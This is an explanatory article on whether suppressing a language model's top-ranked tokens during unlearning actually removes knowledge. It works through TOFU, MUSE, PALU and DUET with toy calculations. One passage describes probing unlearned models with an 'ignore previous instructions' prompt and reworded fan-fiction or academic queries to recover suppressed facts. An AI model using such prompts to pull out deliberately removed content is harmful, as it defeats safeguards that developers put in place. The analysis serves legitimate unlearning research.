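# Does suppressing a language model's most likely tokens remove what it knows?

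## What is logit suppression, and what would it mean for knowledge to survive it?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each step, the model gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to appear next. Logit suppression means lowering the scores of chosen tokens so that the model stops writing them. Developers can do this with a rule that runs while the model generates text, or with further training that changes the model itself. The training approach is part of machine unlearning, a field that aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. People want this because models pick up private details, copyrighted passages, and hazardous instructions in training.

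Some unlearning methods lower the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens at a position. If the model then stops stating a fact, the fact may be gone, or it may remain in the lower-ranked tokens, in other phrasings or inside the network.

### From final vector to chosen token

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark about invented authors, includes a question about the main genre of a writer named Carmen Montenegro. The answer is historical fiction. Suppose a model has written "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of" and must pick the next token.

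The text so far passes through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces a list of numbers called the final vector for this position. The model multiplies that vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. To get a token's logit, it multiplies each number in the vector by the matching number in the token's row and adds the products. Real final vectors hold thousands of numbers, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 and about 128,000 in Llama 3.1, both open models from Meta. The toy model below has a final vector of two numbers, (2, 1), and a vocabulary of five tokens. Its values are illustrative.

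| Token | Row of the matrix | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | (2, 1) | 5 | 148.4 | 0.826 |
| Period | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.112 |
| Romance | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.4 | 0.041 |
| Mystery | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.015 |
| Science | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.006 |

The last column comes from a formula called softmax, which turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. Writing $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$, its probability is

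$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The fourth column adds up to 179.6, so the probability of "Historical" is 148.4 divided by 179.6, or 0.826. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. A token whose logit is two points higher than another's is always about 7.4 times as probable. All five logits are computed from the same two numbers, so a change to the final vector that lowers one logit will usually change others.

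The decoding rule determines which token is chosen. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability, so this model would write "Historical" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would produce "Historical" about 83% of the time, "Period" about 11% and "Romance" about 4%. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

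### Removing knowledge and suppressing its output

Unlearning research divides the training data into a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds the rest. A model trained only on the retain set, called a retain model, shows how a model behaves when it never learned the forget set. It will still answer a question about Carmen Montenegro, prefer some genres to others, and sometimes guess correctly. Forgetting therefore means resembling the retain model, and a score of zero on every question would overshoot. Residual knowledge is information about the forget set that someone can still obtain from a model after unlearning, beyond what they could obtain from a retain model.

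Retraining serves as the reference because data left out of training cannot have shaped the weights, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every deletion request. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks also because retraining excludes only particular documents, and a model can generalise to content it was never shown. A model trained without a single copyrighted image of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him. This is mostly not a problem with invented authors, since no other document mentions them.

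The same paper separates two goals that are both called "unlearning": removing the influence of data from a model's parameters and keeping content out of its outputs. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a systematization of existing work, sorts unlearning methods along a similar line. Removal-intended unlearning aims to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set, while suppression-intended unlearning restricts the model's outputs and accepts that it may still encode that knowledge. Data protection law may require removal, but suppression may be enough for a company that only wants its chatbot to stop repeating hazardous material.

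These labels describe what a method's designers intended, which can differ from its effect. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent, the best-known training method, as removal, but then review evidence that it mostly teaches a model to respond incorrectly whenever a forget-set question appears in the prompt. Their formal definition of unlearning requires only that the model's output distribution be as close as possible to that of a retrained model, and a model could meet this requirement on every ordinary prompt with the fact still in its weights. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which perfect unlearning eliminates all information related to the forget set and making the target answer less likely is not enough. But the forgetting part of the paper's own training objective acts on the output logits, so experiments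 are needed to show whether it affects anything deeper in the model.

Logit suppression takes four main forms:

- Masking during generation sets the scores of forbidden tokens very low at each step and leaves the weights untouched.
- Gradient ascent runs the ordinary training loss in reverse on the forget set, which drives down the probability of the answer's tokens, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) presents as a drop-in fix for that loss, does so more slowly and with less risk of wrecking the model.
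- Top-K flattening trains the K highest logits at a position towards one common value, as in PALU, the method of Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*.
- Flattening the whole vocabulary trains all the logits towards equality, so that every token becomes about as likely as any other, which is the approach of Entesari and colleagues.

Masking leaves the network's weights unchanged, so whatever they encode is unchanged too. The trained forms of suppression do change the weights, so we can't tell whether the encoded knowledge survives without examining the network.

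### Where knowledge could survive, and who could find it

A method could stop the model from writing "Historical" at the position in the example and still leave the fact in the scores of the other tokens there. "Period" ranks second and means nearly the same thing. Even without a synonym, the pattern of scores across the tail (all the tokens outside the top K) might differ from the pattern a retain model would produce.

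The fact could also come out elsewhere in the text. Lowering the logit of "Historical" after "in the genre of" may not change what the model writes when a user words the question differently, or when the answer is a description such as "novels set in earlier centuries". Or the fact could remain in the earlier layers and the weights without reaching the output. Researchers look for it there with tools such as the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's activations to see which tokens score highest.

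How much of this someone can find depends on their access to the model. A user of a chat product may read only one answer per question, in the simplest case the greedy one. They could also ask the same question a hundred times, or read the token probabilities if the provider exposes them. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can inspect every layer or train the model a little further. Knowledge targeted by unlearning sometimes returns after such training, which researchers call relearning.

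Reading many sampled answers can lead to a very different conclusion than reading one. Suppose unlearning lowers the logit of "Historical" from 5 to 2.9 and changes nothing else. "Period", at 3, now has the highest logit, so greedy decoding no longer produces "Historical". But softmax still gives "Historical" a probability of 0.37, so it will appear in more than a third of sampled answers. Maini and colleagues call the general case the "illusion of forgetting", in which the model starts to answer wrongly under greedy decoding but assigns the same probability as before to the answer that unlearning targeted.

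Whether suppression removes what a model knows depends on where one looks for the knowledge and who is looking, so a method can pass in one combination and fail in another. If a masked model sits behind a chat window that returns only greedy text, the user may learn nothing at the masked position, although the weights hold everything they held before. Someone with the weights can also sample from the model, but a chat user can't retrain it, so recovering a fact by retraining proves little about what a chat user could get. Greedy answers that don't reveal the fact are also weak evidence that it is hidden from someone with more access.

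### The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks

Most of the relevant experiments use one of two benchmarks. One is TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning. To build it, Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. They fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs (a short extra round of training) and then apply an unlearning method to 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data. Because the authors are fictional, the model can learn about them only from fine-tuning. Making a retain model, which gets the same fine-tuning without the forgotten authors, therefore takes little extra work. The model does learn the facts. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rises from 0.36 before fine-tuning to 0.98 after it on ROUGE, a measure of how much of the correct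 text an answer reproduces.

The central measurement is the truth ratio. For each question Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase of the right answer, $\tilde a$, and five wrong answers $\hat a$ of the same form. For Carmen Montenegro the paraphrase gives her primary literary genre as historical fiction, and a wrong answer puts romance in its place. The ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the right one, with each probability adjusted for the answer's length in tokens:

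$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

A low ratio means the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the alternatives, and a ratio near one means it gives them nearly equal probability. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

Forget quality compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on all the forget-set questions with those of the retain model. It is the p-value from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value below the customary threshold of 0.05 is taken as evidence that the two models differ. On the 5 per cent split, Zhai and colleagues report a forget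 quality of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Llama 2 before any unlearning, against 1 for the retain model. The threshold is hard to reach, and none of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried got past it on the smallest forget set.

Forget quality is a more thorough test than a count of correct answers because it uses probabilities and a paraphrase, but it can still miss knowledge that survives. A high p-value means the test found no difference from the retain model, which doesn't prove that none exists. The test also pools all the questions, so a model could match the retain model's overall distribution and still know particular answers. The truth ratio uses only one paraphrase per question and doesn't examine the network's internals.

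The companion score, model utility, measures how well a model keeps what unlearning should leave intact. It combines three measures (probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio) on three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one very low result lowers it sharply. For example, eight results of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. In the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, Llama 2 scores 0.6276 before unlearning and the retain model scores 0.6266, so a good unlearning method should leave the score at about 0.63.

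*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles collected after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter books. Three of its six criteria reflect the wishes of the data's owner, who wants no verbatim copying, no knowledge of the content and no sign that the text was in the training data. The other three reflect the needs of the company running the model, which needs it to stay useful, handle large forget sets and withstand repeated removal requests.

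Two of the MUSE scores measure text overlap. VerbMem compares the model's continuation of a forget-set passage with the real one, and KnowMem compares its answers to questions about the text with the correct answers. On the news articles, the model scores 58.4 on VerbMem and 63.9 on KnowMem before unlearning. A model retrained without the forget set still scores 20.8 and 33.1, since some overlap comes from common phrasing and lucky guesses. Gradient ascent on its own reduces both scores to zero, but it also reduces the score on retained material to zero, which means it has broken the model.

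PrivLeak, the third score, uses a membership inference test, which predicts whether a text was in a model's training data from the probabilities the model gives it. The score is the relative difference between the test's success on the unlearned model and its success on the retrained one, so zero is ideal. A large negative value means that the test can still identify the forget set as training data, and the news model scores −99.8 before unlearning. A large positive value means that unlearning has pushed the text's probability abnormally low, which also reveals that the text was in the training data. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set scores 108.1 on the news articles.

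VerbMem and KnowMem measure what someone could learn from the model's answers, while PrivLeak and the truth ratio measure what someone could learn from its probabilities. None of these scores measures what someone with the weights could recover, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not probe the intermediate layers. Ren and colleagues raise another problem with both benchmarks. The models learn the material by fine-tuning shortly before they have to unlearn it, and knowledge learned this way can fade under any further training, so some of the measured unlearning may be ordinary forgetting.

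## Why would suppressing only the top tokens be thought enough?

At any point in a text, a language model gives most of its vocabulary almost no chance of appearing next. Zhai and colleagues call this vocabulary sparsity, and they use it to justify PALU, the method that flattens only the top K logits. Their argument runs as follows:

1. At each step, a small set of high-probability tokens decides what the model writes.
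2. Changing the scores of all the other tokens has a negligible effect on the output.
3. Training on the whole vocabulary costs more and harms ordinary language, because function words that keep a sentence fluent are often in the tail.
4. So flattening the K highest logits is enough.

"Flattening" here means raising entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

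Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest, at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. In the five-token example about Carmen Montenegro's genre, where "Historical" has a probability of 0.826, the entropy is 0.63 and the maximum is 1.61. Entesari and colleagues try to raise entropy across the whole vocabulary. Zhai and colleagues agree that this is the better target in theory, but consider it unnecessary and too computationally demanding in practice. They also reject lowering only the correct token, which would take the least computation, because its probability could pass to a synonym such as "Period".

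The claim about decoding is plausible for ordinary use. "Historical" and "Period" together hold 94% of the probability in the example, and greedy decoding always picks "Historical". Many chat systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, so a user would never see most of the tail. The claims about harm and about what counts as "enough" need evidence.

### How PALU works

PALU starts with the forget set's questions and answers, and a frozen copy of the original model. One answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction".

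1. A language model such as DistilBERT or GPT-4 marks the spans that carry sensitive content, here "historical fiction". Zhai and colleagues checked the marking by hand, found it more than 98% accurate and corrected the errors.
2. PALU selects the first three tokens of each span, on the theory that a wrong start will divert the rest of the answer. Most spans in TOFU are only two to six tokens long.
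3. At each selected position, the frozen model supplies the K tokens with the highest logits. This list stays fixed throughout training.
4. A loss pulls the logits of those K tokens towards a common value, c.
5. At ordinary positions, such as "writes in the genre of", a second loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

Any sensitive tokens after the third receive no loss at all. The loss in step 4 is the average squared distance from c:

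$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}K} (z_i - c)^2$$

PALU sets c to the average of all the model's current logits. The five logits in the example are 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so c starts at 2.2. With K set to 3, the loss is (2.8² + 0.8² + 0.2²) / 3, or 2.84. If training could move the top three logits to 2.2 and leave the other two alone, "Historical", "Period" and "Romance" would each have a probability of 0.29, so the model would no longer favour the right answer over "Romance". "Mystery" would have a probability of 0.09 and "Science" 0.03.

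The loss in step 5 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i^{\text{ref}} \log \frac{p_i^{\text{ref}}}{p_i}$$

Here $p^{\text{ref}}$ comes from the frozen model and $p$ from the model in training. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient λ sets how heavily this protection is weighted relative to the flattening.

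The saving in computation comes from step 4. For an answer of T tokens, an ordinary forgetting loss sends corrections through T times the vocabulary size in logits, while PALU's sends them through at most T times K. But the total saving must be smaller than that, because sensitive tokens make up only 27.5% of the answers in the 5 per cent TOFU split, and the KL term compares full distributions at the other positions. The model also has to compute every logit to find the average that serves as c. Zhai and colleagues measure training speed in epochs (passes through the data), not time. PALU's forget quality levels off by epoch 5, and NPO needs nearly twice as many epochs.

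### Results on TOFU and MUSE

Zhai and colleagues compare PALU with seven other methods on TOFU. Three of them are useful here: NPO, targeted preference optimization (TPO), which suppresses only the sensitive tokens of an answer, and PDU, the whole-vocabulary flattening method of Entesari and colleagues. These are the results on the 5 per cent split:

| Method | Forget quality, Llama 2 7B | Model utility, Llama 2 7B | Forget quality, Llama 3.1 8B | Model utility, Llama 3.1 8B |
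|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.6284 | 0.5920 | 0.6284 | 0.6006 |
| TPO | 0.6284 | 0.5862 | 0.7216 | 0.5921 |
| PDU | 0.0021 | 0.5111 | 0.5226 | 0.5705 |
| PALU | 0.7126 | 0.6238 | 0.9238 | 0.6162 |
| Retain model | 1.0000 | 0.6266 | 1.0000 | 0.6323 |

Apart from the retain model, PALU has the best score in every column. Zhai and colleagues report a 13.4% improvement in forget quality over TPO on Llama 2, but forget quality is a p-value and doesn't measure how much the model forgot. The split has 200 questions, so the gap between the two cumulative distributions can only change in steps of 1/200. A p-value of 0.6284 corresponds to a gap of 0.075, and 0.7126 to a gap of 0.070. PALU's lead over NPO and TPO on Llama 2 is therefore one question. On Llama 3.1, its lead over TPO is about three questions. The utility results are a better argument for PALU, since on Llama 2 it loses almost no utility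 and the other methods lose between 0.03 and 0.12.

Comparing PDU with PALU can't isolate the effect of K, because the two methods also differ in the positions they train on and in how they balance forgetting against retention. PDU's weak results on Llama 2 are therefore not clear evidence against flattening the whole vocabulary.

In the MUSE results, lower scores mean that the model reproduces less of the forget set:

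| Model | News, knowledge | News, verbatim | Books, knowledge | Books, verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.6443 | 0.5789 | 0.4712 | 0.9970 |
| PALU | 0.4442 | 0.2700 | 0.2896 | 0.2052 |
| Retain model | 0.3279 | 0.2016 | 0.3029 | 0.1445 |

On the books, PALU brings the knowledge score slightly below the retain model's. On the news articles, it removes 82% of the excess in verbatim memorization but only 63% of the excess in knowledge. The unlearned model still answers ordinary questions about the articles better than a model that never saw them, so anyone can get some of that knowledge by asking. PALU also lowers the score for knowledge the model should have kept, from 0.5552 to 0.4652 on news and from 0.6913 to 0.6163 on books.

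Zhai and colleagues print six sample answers from TOFU and conclude that PALU erases the sensitive information completely in all of them. One question is about which romance writers influenced the invented author Aysha Al-Hashim, and the correct answer is Nicholas Sparks and Nora Roberts. PALU's model outputs "Barbara Cartland and Nicholas". The "Nicholas" could be a remnant of the fact or a lucky guess, since Sparks is a famous romance writer, but the retain model's answer gives two other people. The flattened positions can also produce odd text, as in another answer that describes a man's father as "a everybody's friend".

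Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested PALU independently in *What Should LLMs Forget*, as a baseline for their own method. They used RWKU, a benchmark about real people such as Stephen King, whom models learn about in their original training. On Llama 3 8B, PALU reduced the average overlap with the correct answers from 76.9 to 38.0, and from 74.7 to 35.6 on questions designed to draw out forgotten facts. The benchmark has no retain model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 38.0 comes from guessing. Xu and colleagues' own method reduced the average to 22.6, but it trains the model to refuse, and a refusal lowers the score whether or not the fact is gone.

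### How many tokens count as the top?

The best test of vocabulary sparsity is an experiment that changes K and keeps the rest of the method the same. Zhai and colleagues tried 1, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and the full vocabulary. On Llama 2 7B, utility collapsed to about 0.0001 at K = 1 and recovered quickly as K grew. The gains levelled off around 5,000, and flattening the full vocabulary improved forgetting only marginally. They repeated the larger settings on Llama 2 13B, whose retain model has a utility of 0.6064:

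| K | Share of the vocabulary | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.2521 | 0.5704 |
| 5,000 | 15.6% | 0.5028 | 0.5723 |
| 10,000 | 31.3% | 0.5028 | 0.5866 |
| All 32,000 | 100% | 0.3921 | 0.5846 |

These results support the claim that good forget quality doesn't require training on every token. All four values are above 0.05, so the usual test finds no difference from the retain model. But the results don't support the claim that flattening the less likely tokens harms the model. Flattening the whole vocabulary preserved slightly more utility than flattening 5,000 tokens, and flattening 10,000 preserved the most. These differences are small and could be noise.

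Five thousand tokens is also a lot for "a small set of high-probability candidates". It is 15.6% of Llama 2's vocabulary and 3.9% of Llama 3.1's. After "in the genre of", the top 5,000 would include every plausible genre and thousands of tokens that make no sense there. If a few candidates decide the output, flattening only the top 20 or 100 should work, but the experiment has no setting between 1 and 1,000. PALU's success at 5,000 therefore shows that the forgetting loss can leave out most of the vocabulary, but not that only the few likely tokens matter.

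The collapse at K = 1 needs a better explanation than the one Zhai and colleagues give. They say that suppressing a single token is inherently unstable because its probability easily moves to synonyms. That would explain a failure to forget, because the model would write "Period" in place of "Historical" and still reveal the genre. But the utility score leaves out the forgotten authors, and a synonym in an answer about Carmen Montenegro wouldn't explain why the model fails questions about anything else.

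The collapse may come partly from the score being a harmonic mean of nine results. A single result of 0.00001 would bring it down to about 0.0001 even if the other eight were 0.6. Zhai and colleagues report only the combined score for this run, so it is unclear whether the model broke completely or failed on one measure.

Another possible cause is that the loss is averaged over K tokens, which makes the gradient on any one logit 2(z − c)/K. The top token gets the full gradient at K = 1 and one five-thousandth of it at K = 5,000. Unless λ changes to compensate, the K = 1 run therefore suppresses the most likely token much more strongly, relative to the KL term that protects ordinary text. The 7B experiment also applied the forgetting loss to the full answer instead of the first three sensitive tokens, so it may have suppressed some common words too. A K = 1 run with a rescaled loss would test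 this hypothesis.

### DUET and the top 1,000

Like PALU, *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) ignores most of the vocabulary. It trains a model to copy the effect of an instruction. The "teacher" is the original model with a prompt telling it to answer as if it had never known about Harry Potter. The "student" starts as the same model but sees only the question. Training moves the student's logits towards the teacher's at the first position of the answer, and only for the K tokens that the teacher ranks highest. The paper's reason for this limit is similar to PALU's: with such a large vocabulary, many of the shifts caused by the prompt don't affect the output, and copying all of them could let noise dominate.

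The method needs very little data, about 100 questions on Harry Potter and 100 on other subjects. On Llama 3.2 3B with K = 1,000, the overlap with correct answers to 500 Harry Potter questions fell from 39.99 to 5.98. The score on retained questions fell from 84.29 to 78.33. Zhong and colleagues also varied K, and reported the general-knowledge exam MMLU alongside the other two scores:

| K | Harry Potter questions (lower is better) | Retained questions | MMLU |
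|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.66 | 63.23 | 58.83 |
| 1,000 | 6.12 | 76.33 | 61.45 |
| 5,000 | 9.62 | 74.59 | 59.38 |

At K = 1, DUET's model scores 13 points lower on retained questions than at K = 1,000. This is a real loss but far smaller than PALU's collapse, so training on one token is not always catastrophic. However, the two experiments take their top tokens from different models. PALU takes them from the original model, so they include the answer to be suppressed. DUET takes them from a teacher that is refusing to answer, so its top token is likely to be the start of a refusal, and training may raise that token's logit.

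The correct answer may therefore be outside DUET's top-K set, where the loss does not act on it directly. Zhong and colleagues show that after training, words related to Harry Potter drop out of the ten highest logits and words such as "Unfortunately" replace them. But a token that fell only from first place to eleventh would also drop out of the top ten.

Their comparison with full-vocabulary training doesn't test whether tokens outside the top K matter at the positions where forgetting should happen, because they kept the top-K loss on the Harry Potter questions. They changed only the protection for other questions, replacing it with a KL term over all tokens. The Harry Potter score was 6.16 in one run, close to the usual result, and 30.33 in another, which means that the model had forgotten little.

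Zhong and colleagues looked for residual knowledge with different prompts. An instruction to ignore previous instructions raised the score only from 5.98 to 7.27, although it restored most of the prompted teacher's knowledge. They then rewrote 100 questions as academic enquiries or requests for fan fiction, and collected ten answers to each. A judge model found the target information in 35.6% of cases. Gradient ascent was slightly worse, at 39.8%, so this weakness isn't specific to top-K training. But the result shows that a model can still reveal a fact when a question is reworded, even if its leading tokens were controlled for the original wording.

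### Probability and information

Xu and colleagues measured how much probability the top tokens hold. They compared 50 real facts with 50 invented ones, at the position where the model has to produce the key word of the answer:

| Average at the key word | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top token | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the top five tokens | 0.89 | 0.51 |
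| Entropy | 1.42 | 3.96 |

When a model knows a fact, five tokens out of about 128,000 hold most of the probability, as Zhai and colleagues assume, but when it has never seen the fact, almost half the probability is outside the top five. Unlearning is supposed to make a known fact look like one the model has never seen, so the lower-ranked tokens should matter more to the output as unlearning succeeds. Xu and colleagues found that the combined probability of the top k tokens still rises quickly with k in unlearned models, but a set large enough for a known fact may be too small for a forgotten one.

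Their own method raises entropy using only the top 50 or 100 tokens, and they prove that this is a good approximation when those tokens hold nearly all the probability. If the tokens outside the top k hold a share ε of the probability, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the error in the entropy is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(\log k + 1 + \log V + |\log \varepsilon|)$$

With k = 100, V = 128,000 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.22, which is small compared with the entropies in the table. With ε = 0.1, this upper bound rises to 1.97, which is more than the entropy of a typical known fact.

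Even a perfect approximation of the entropy would be a poor measure of what someone could learn from the tail, because entropy weights each token by its probability and rare tokens barely affect it. Someone can still learn from the ratio between two rare tokens' probabilities, however small both are. Suppose that, after unlearning, the model gives "Tudor" a probability of 0.0002 and "Martian" a probability of 0.00001 at the position where the genre should appear. Together they would turn up in about one answer in 5,000. But "Tudor" is 20 times as likely as "Martian", and if the retain model gives the two equal probabilities, that ratio is a clue that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction.

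Zhai and colleagues say PALU preserves the model's general performance because it leaves the relative distances between tail logits unaffected. If those distances are unaffected, any clue in them survives too. In the five-token example, "Mystery" is 2.7 times as likely as "Science" both before and after the top three are flattened. Experiments are needed to find out whether real tails contain useful clues, since this can't be determined by measuring how much probability the top tokens hold.

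The vocabulary-sparsity argument therefore supports a claim about output: under ordinary decoding, the model should stop writing the suppressed answer at the positions PALU trains on. Zhai and colleagues go further and claim a "comprehensive and robust erasure" of the underlying concept. That conclusion needs an extra premise, that the model knows nothing about the fact beyond what it is likely to write at those positions. Their tests cover benchmark answers, truth ratios and membership inference. They did not:

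- draw many answers to the same question and count how often the fact appears;
- compare the tail's probabilities with those of the retain model;
- reword the TOFU questions or use prompts designed to recover the answers;
- look for the facts in earlier layers, for example with the logit lens;
- train the unlearned model a little further to see whether the facts return.

The only limitation that they list is that they have not extended PALU to models that handle images or sound.

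## Where does the probability go when the top token is pushed down?

The probabilities at a position sum to one, so whatever a suppressed token loses goes to other tokens. Zhai and colleagues reject lowering only the correct token because its probability could pass to a synonym, and they calculate how much the second-ranked token would gain. Their formula is exact when a rule deletes the token during generation, but training changes the other tokens too. The second-ranked token also isn't always a synonym.

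### Removing one token

Suppose a model has learned that an invented author's father was a doctor, and that after "Her father worked as a" it gives "doctor" a probability of 0.80, "physician" 0.12, "nurse" 0.05 and "surgeon" 0.03.

Removing a token $t$ takes its term out of the softmax sum. The remaining terms make up a share $1 - p_t$ of the old sum, so the probability of the runner-up $s$ becomes

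$$p_s' = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}} = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

"Physician" therefore rises to 0.12 / 0.20, or 0.60. "Nurse" rises to 0.25 and "surgeon" to 0.15. Each is five times as likely as before, and greedy decoding now selects "physician" every time.

The gain is larger when the model was more certain. If "doctor" had a probability of 0.99, removing it would make every other token 100 times as likely, and a runner-up that started at 0.006 would also end up at 0.60. Suppression can therefore make a token the usual answer even if the original model almost never produced it.

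Measurements on real facts suggest that a few tokens would take most of the freed probability. Based on the averages that Xu, Qu and colleagues found, if the top token were removed, the next four would hold about two-thirds of the total probability.

### What a training step does to the other tokens

For gradient ascent, the formula needs an assumption: the gaps between the other logits must stay the same. Zhai and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, on the ground that training mainly lowers the target's logit and does not explicitly alter the distances between the rest. But the loss they write down does alter them. It is

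$$\mathcal{L} = \log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative is $1 - p_t$ for the target's logit and $-p_j$ for any other logit. A training step of size η that acts directly on the logits therefore makes these changes:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \eta(1 - p_t), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\, p_j$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the runner-up's logit rises the most. After one step, the ratio between "physician" and "nurse" has grown by a factor of $e^{\eta(p_s - p_k)}$, where $p_s$ and $p_k$ are their probabilities before the step. The effect accumulates, because a larger probability brings a larger increase at the next step. The table compares outright removal with repeated steps of size 1:

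| Token | Before | After 5 steps | After 7 steps | "Doctor" removed outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| physician | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| nurse | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| surgeon | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

By the seventh step, "physician" has almost all the probability. "Nurse" gains at first and then falls back to where it started. For a small step, a token other than the target gains probability only if

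$$p_j > \sum_i p_i^2 - p_t$$

At the start, the right-hand side is negative, so every other token gains. After five steps it is 0.25, and only "physician" is above it. Continuing to push down a token that is already unlikely also takes probability from the other unlikely tokens and concentrates it on the most likely one. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024).

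This calculation assumes that training can change each logit separately. In a real model, all the logits at a position come from one final vector, and this can reverse the result. If training can change only the final vector in the five-token model from the Carmen Montenegro example, a step against "Historical" moves the vector away from that token's row of the unembedding matrix and towards the probability-weighted average of all the rows. With a step size of 1, the logit of "Historical" falls by 0.44, "Period" by 0.25 and "Mystery" by 0.06.

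"Period" falls more than "Mystery" because its row is more similar to the row for "Historical". The step reduces it from 7.4 to 6.1 times as likely as "Mystery". If synonyms have similar rows in a real model, suppressing one may partly suppress the others. Training also changes the rows and the layers below them, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a synonym gains more or less than the simple formula predicts.

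### When the new top token reveals the fact

Zhai and colleagues define the runner-up as "a semantic synonym or a highly plausible alternative". If "physician" replaces "doctor", the model still reveals the father's profession, but if "teacher" replaces it, the model gives a wrong answer, as a model that never learned the fact probably would. The formula is the same in both cases, so it can't show that the concept survives.

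Some cases fall in between. With "doctor" removed from the example, "physician" and "surgeon" have a combined probability of 0.75, and either word reveals that the father was a doctor. "Nurse" is the wrong job in the right field. Whether that counts as a leak depends on whether the retain model gives medical jobs the same probability.

The same answer can also begin with many different tokens:

- A synonym or a more specific word can express the same fact, such as "physician" or "surgeon".
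- Vocabularies often have separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and for different spellings such as "grey" and "gray".
- A longer phrase can put another word first, as "medical" does in "medical doctor".
- The model can build the word from smaller pieces, for example "doc" followed by "tor".

The last case allows many routes. "Doctor" has five gaps between its letters, and each gap can be a split or not, which gives 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide the word, though only those whose pieces are all in the vocabulary are possible. Models normally see one standard division in training, so the others start with very low probabilities. But a training loss that targets the token "doctor" doesn't directly lower "doc", and removing a token that held 0.99 of the probability would make "doc" 100 times as likely.

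*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes a related problem in multiple-choice tests. Several wordings of a correct answer share its probability, so a test that scores one wording can underestimate what the model knows. The same problem arises after unlearning if researchers measure only the probability of the original wording. That probability can fall because the model has lost the fact, or because it now assigns more probability to another wording.

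A direct test would record the second most likely token at each forgotten answer before training, label it as a synonym or a competing answer, and check which tokens gain probability afterwards. Zhai and colleagues don't report such a count, and the collapse in utility in their K = 1 run isn't evidence about the forgotten authors.

The proportion of synonyms may also depend on how the model learned the fact. Fine-tuning on TOFU uses one wording of the answer to each question, which makes that wording far more probable than its alternatives. The second most likely token may then be what the model would have guessed before fine-tuning, such as a common profession. A synonym is more likely to rank second if the fact appeared in many wordings across a large training set.

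### Where the probability went in trained models

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, looked at the five most likely tokens before and after unlearning. They compared gradient ascent and NPO on KnowUnDo, a set of questions and answers about sensitive details that GPT-4 wrote for testing unlearning. They call the pattern they found a "probability seesaw", and on Llama 2 7B, where the original model had several likely candidates, they describe two stages:

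1. The correct token falls and another likely token takes its place. In their example, the original model's second choice becomes the NPO model's first choice, which they note could still be a sensitive answer.
2. Training goes on to push down the other likely tokens too, and the probability ends up on unrelated ones. Their gradient-ascent model had reached this stage.

Zhai and colleagues predict the first stage. The second is harder to explain with either calculation above, since the loss doesn't target the new top token. It probably happens because the logits depend on the same weights, so continuing to push down one token's logit also changes many others.

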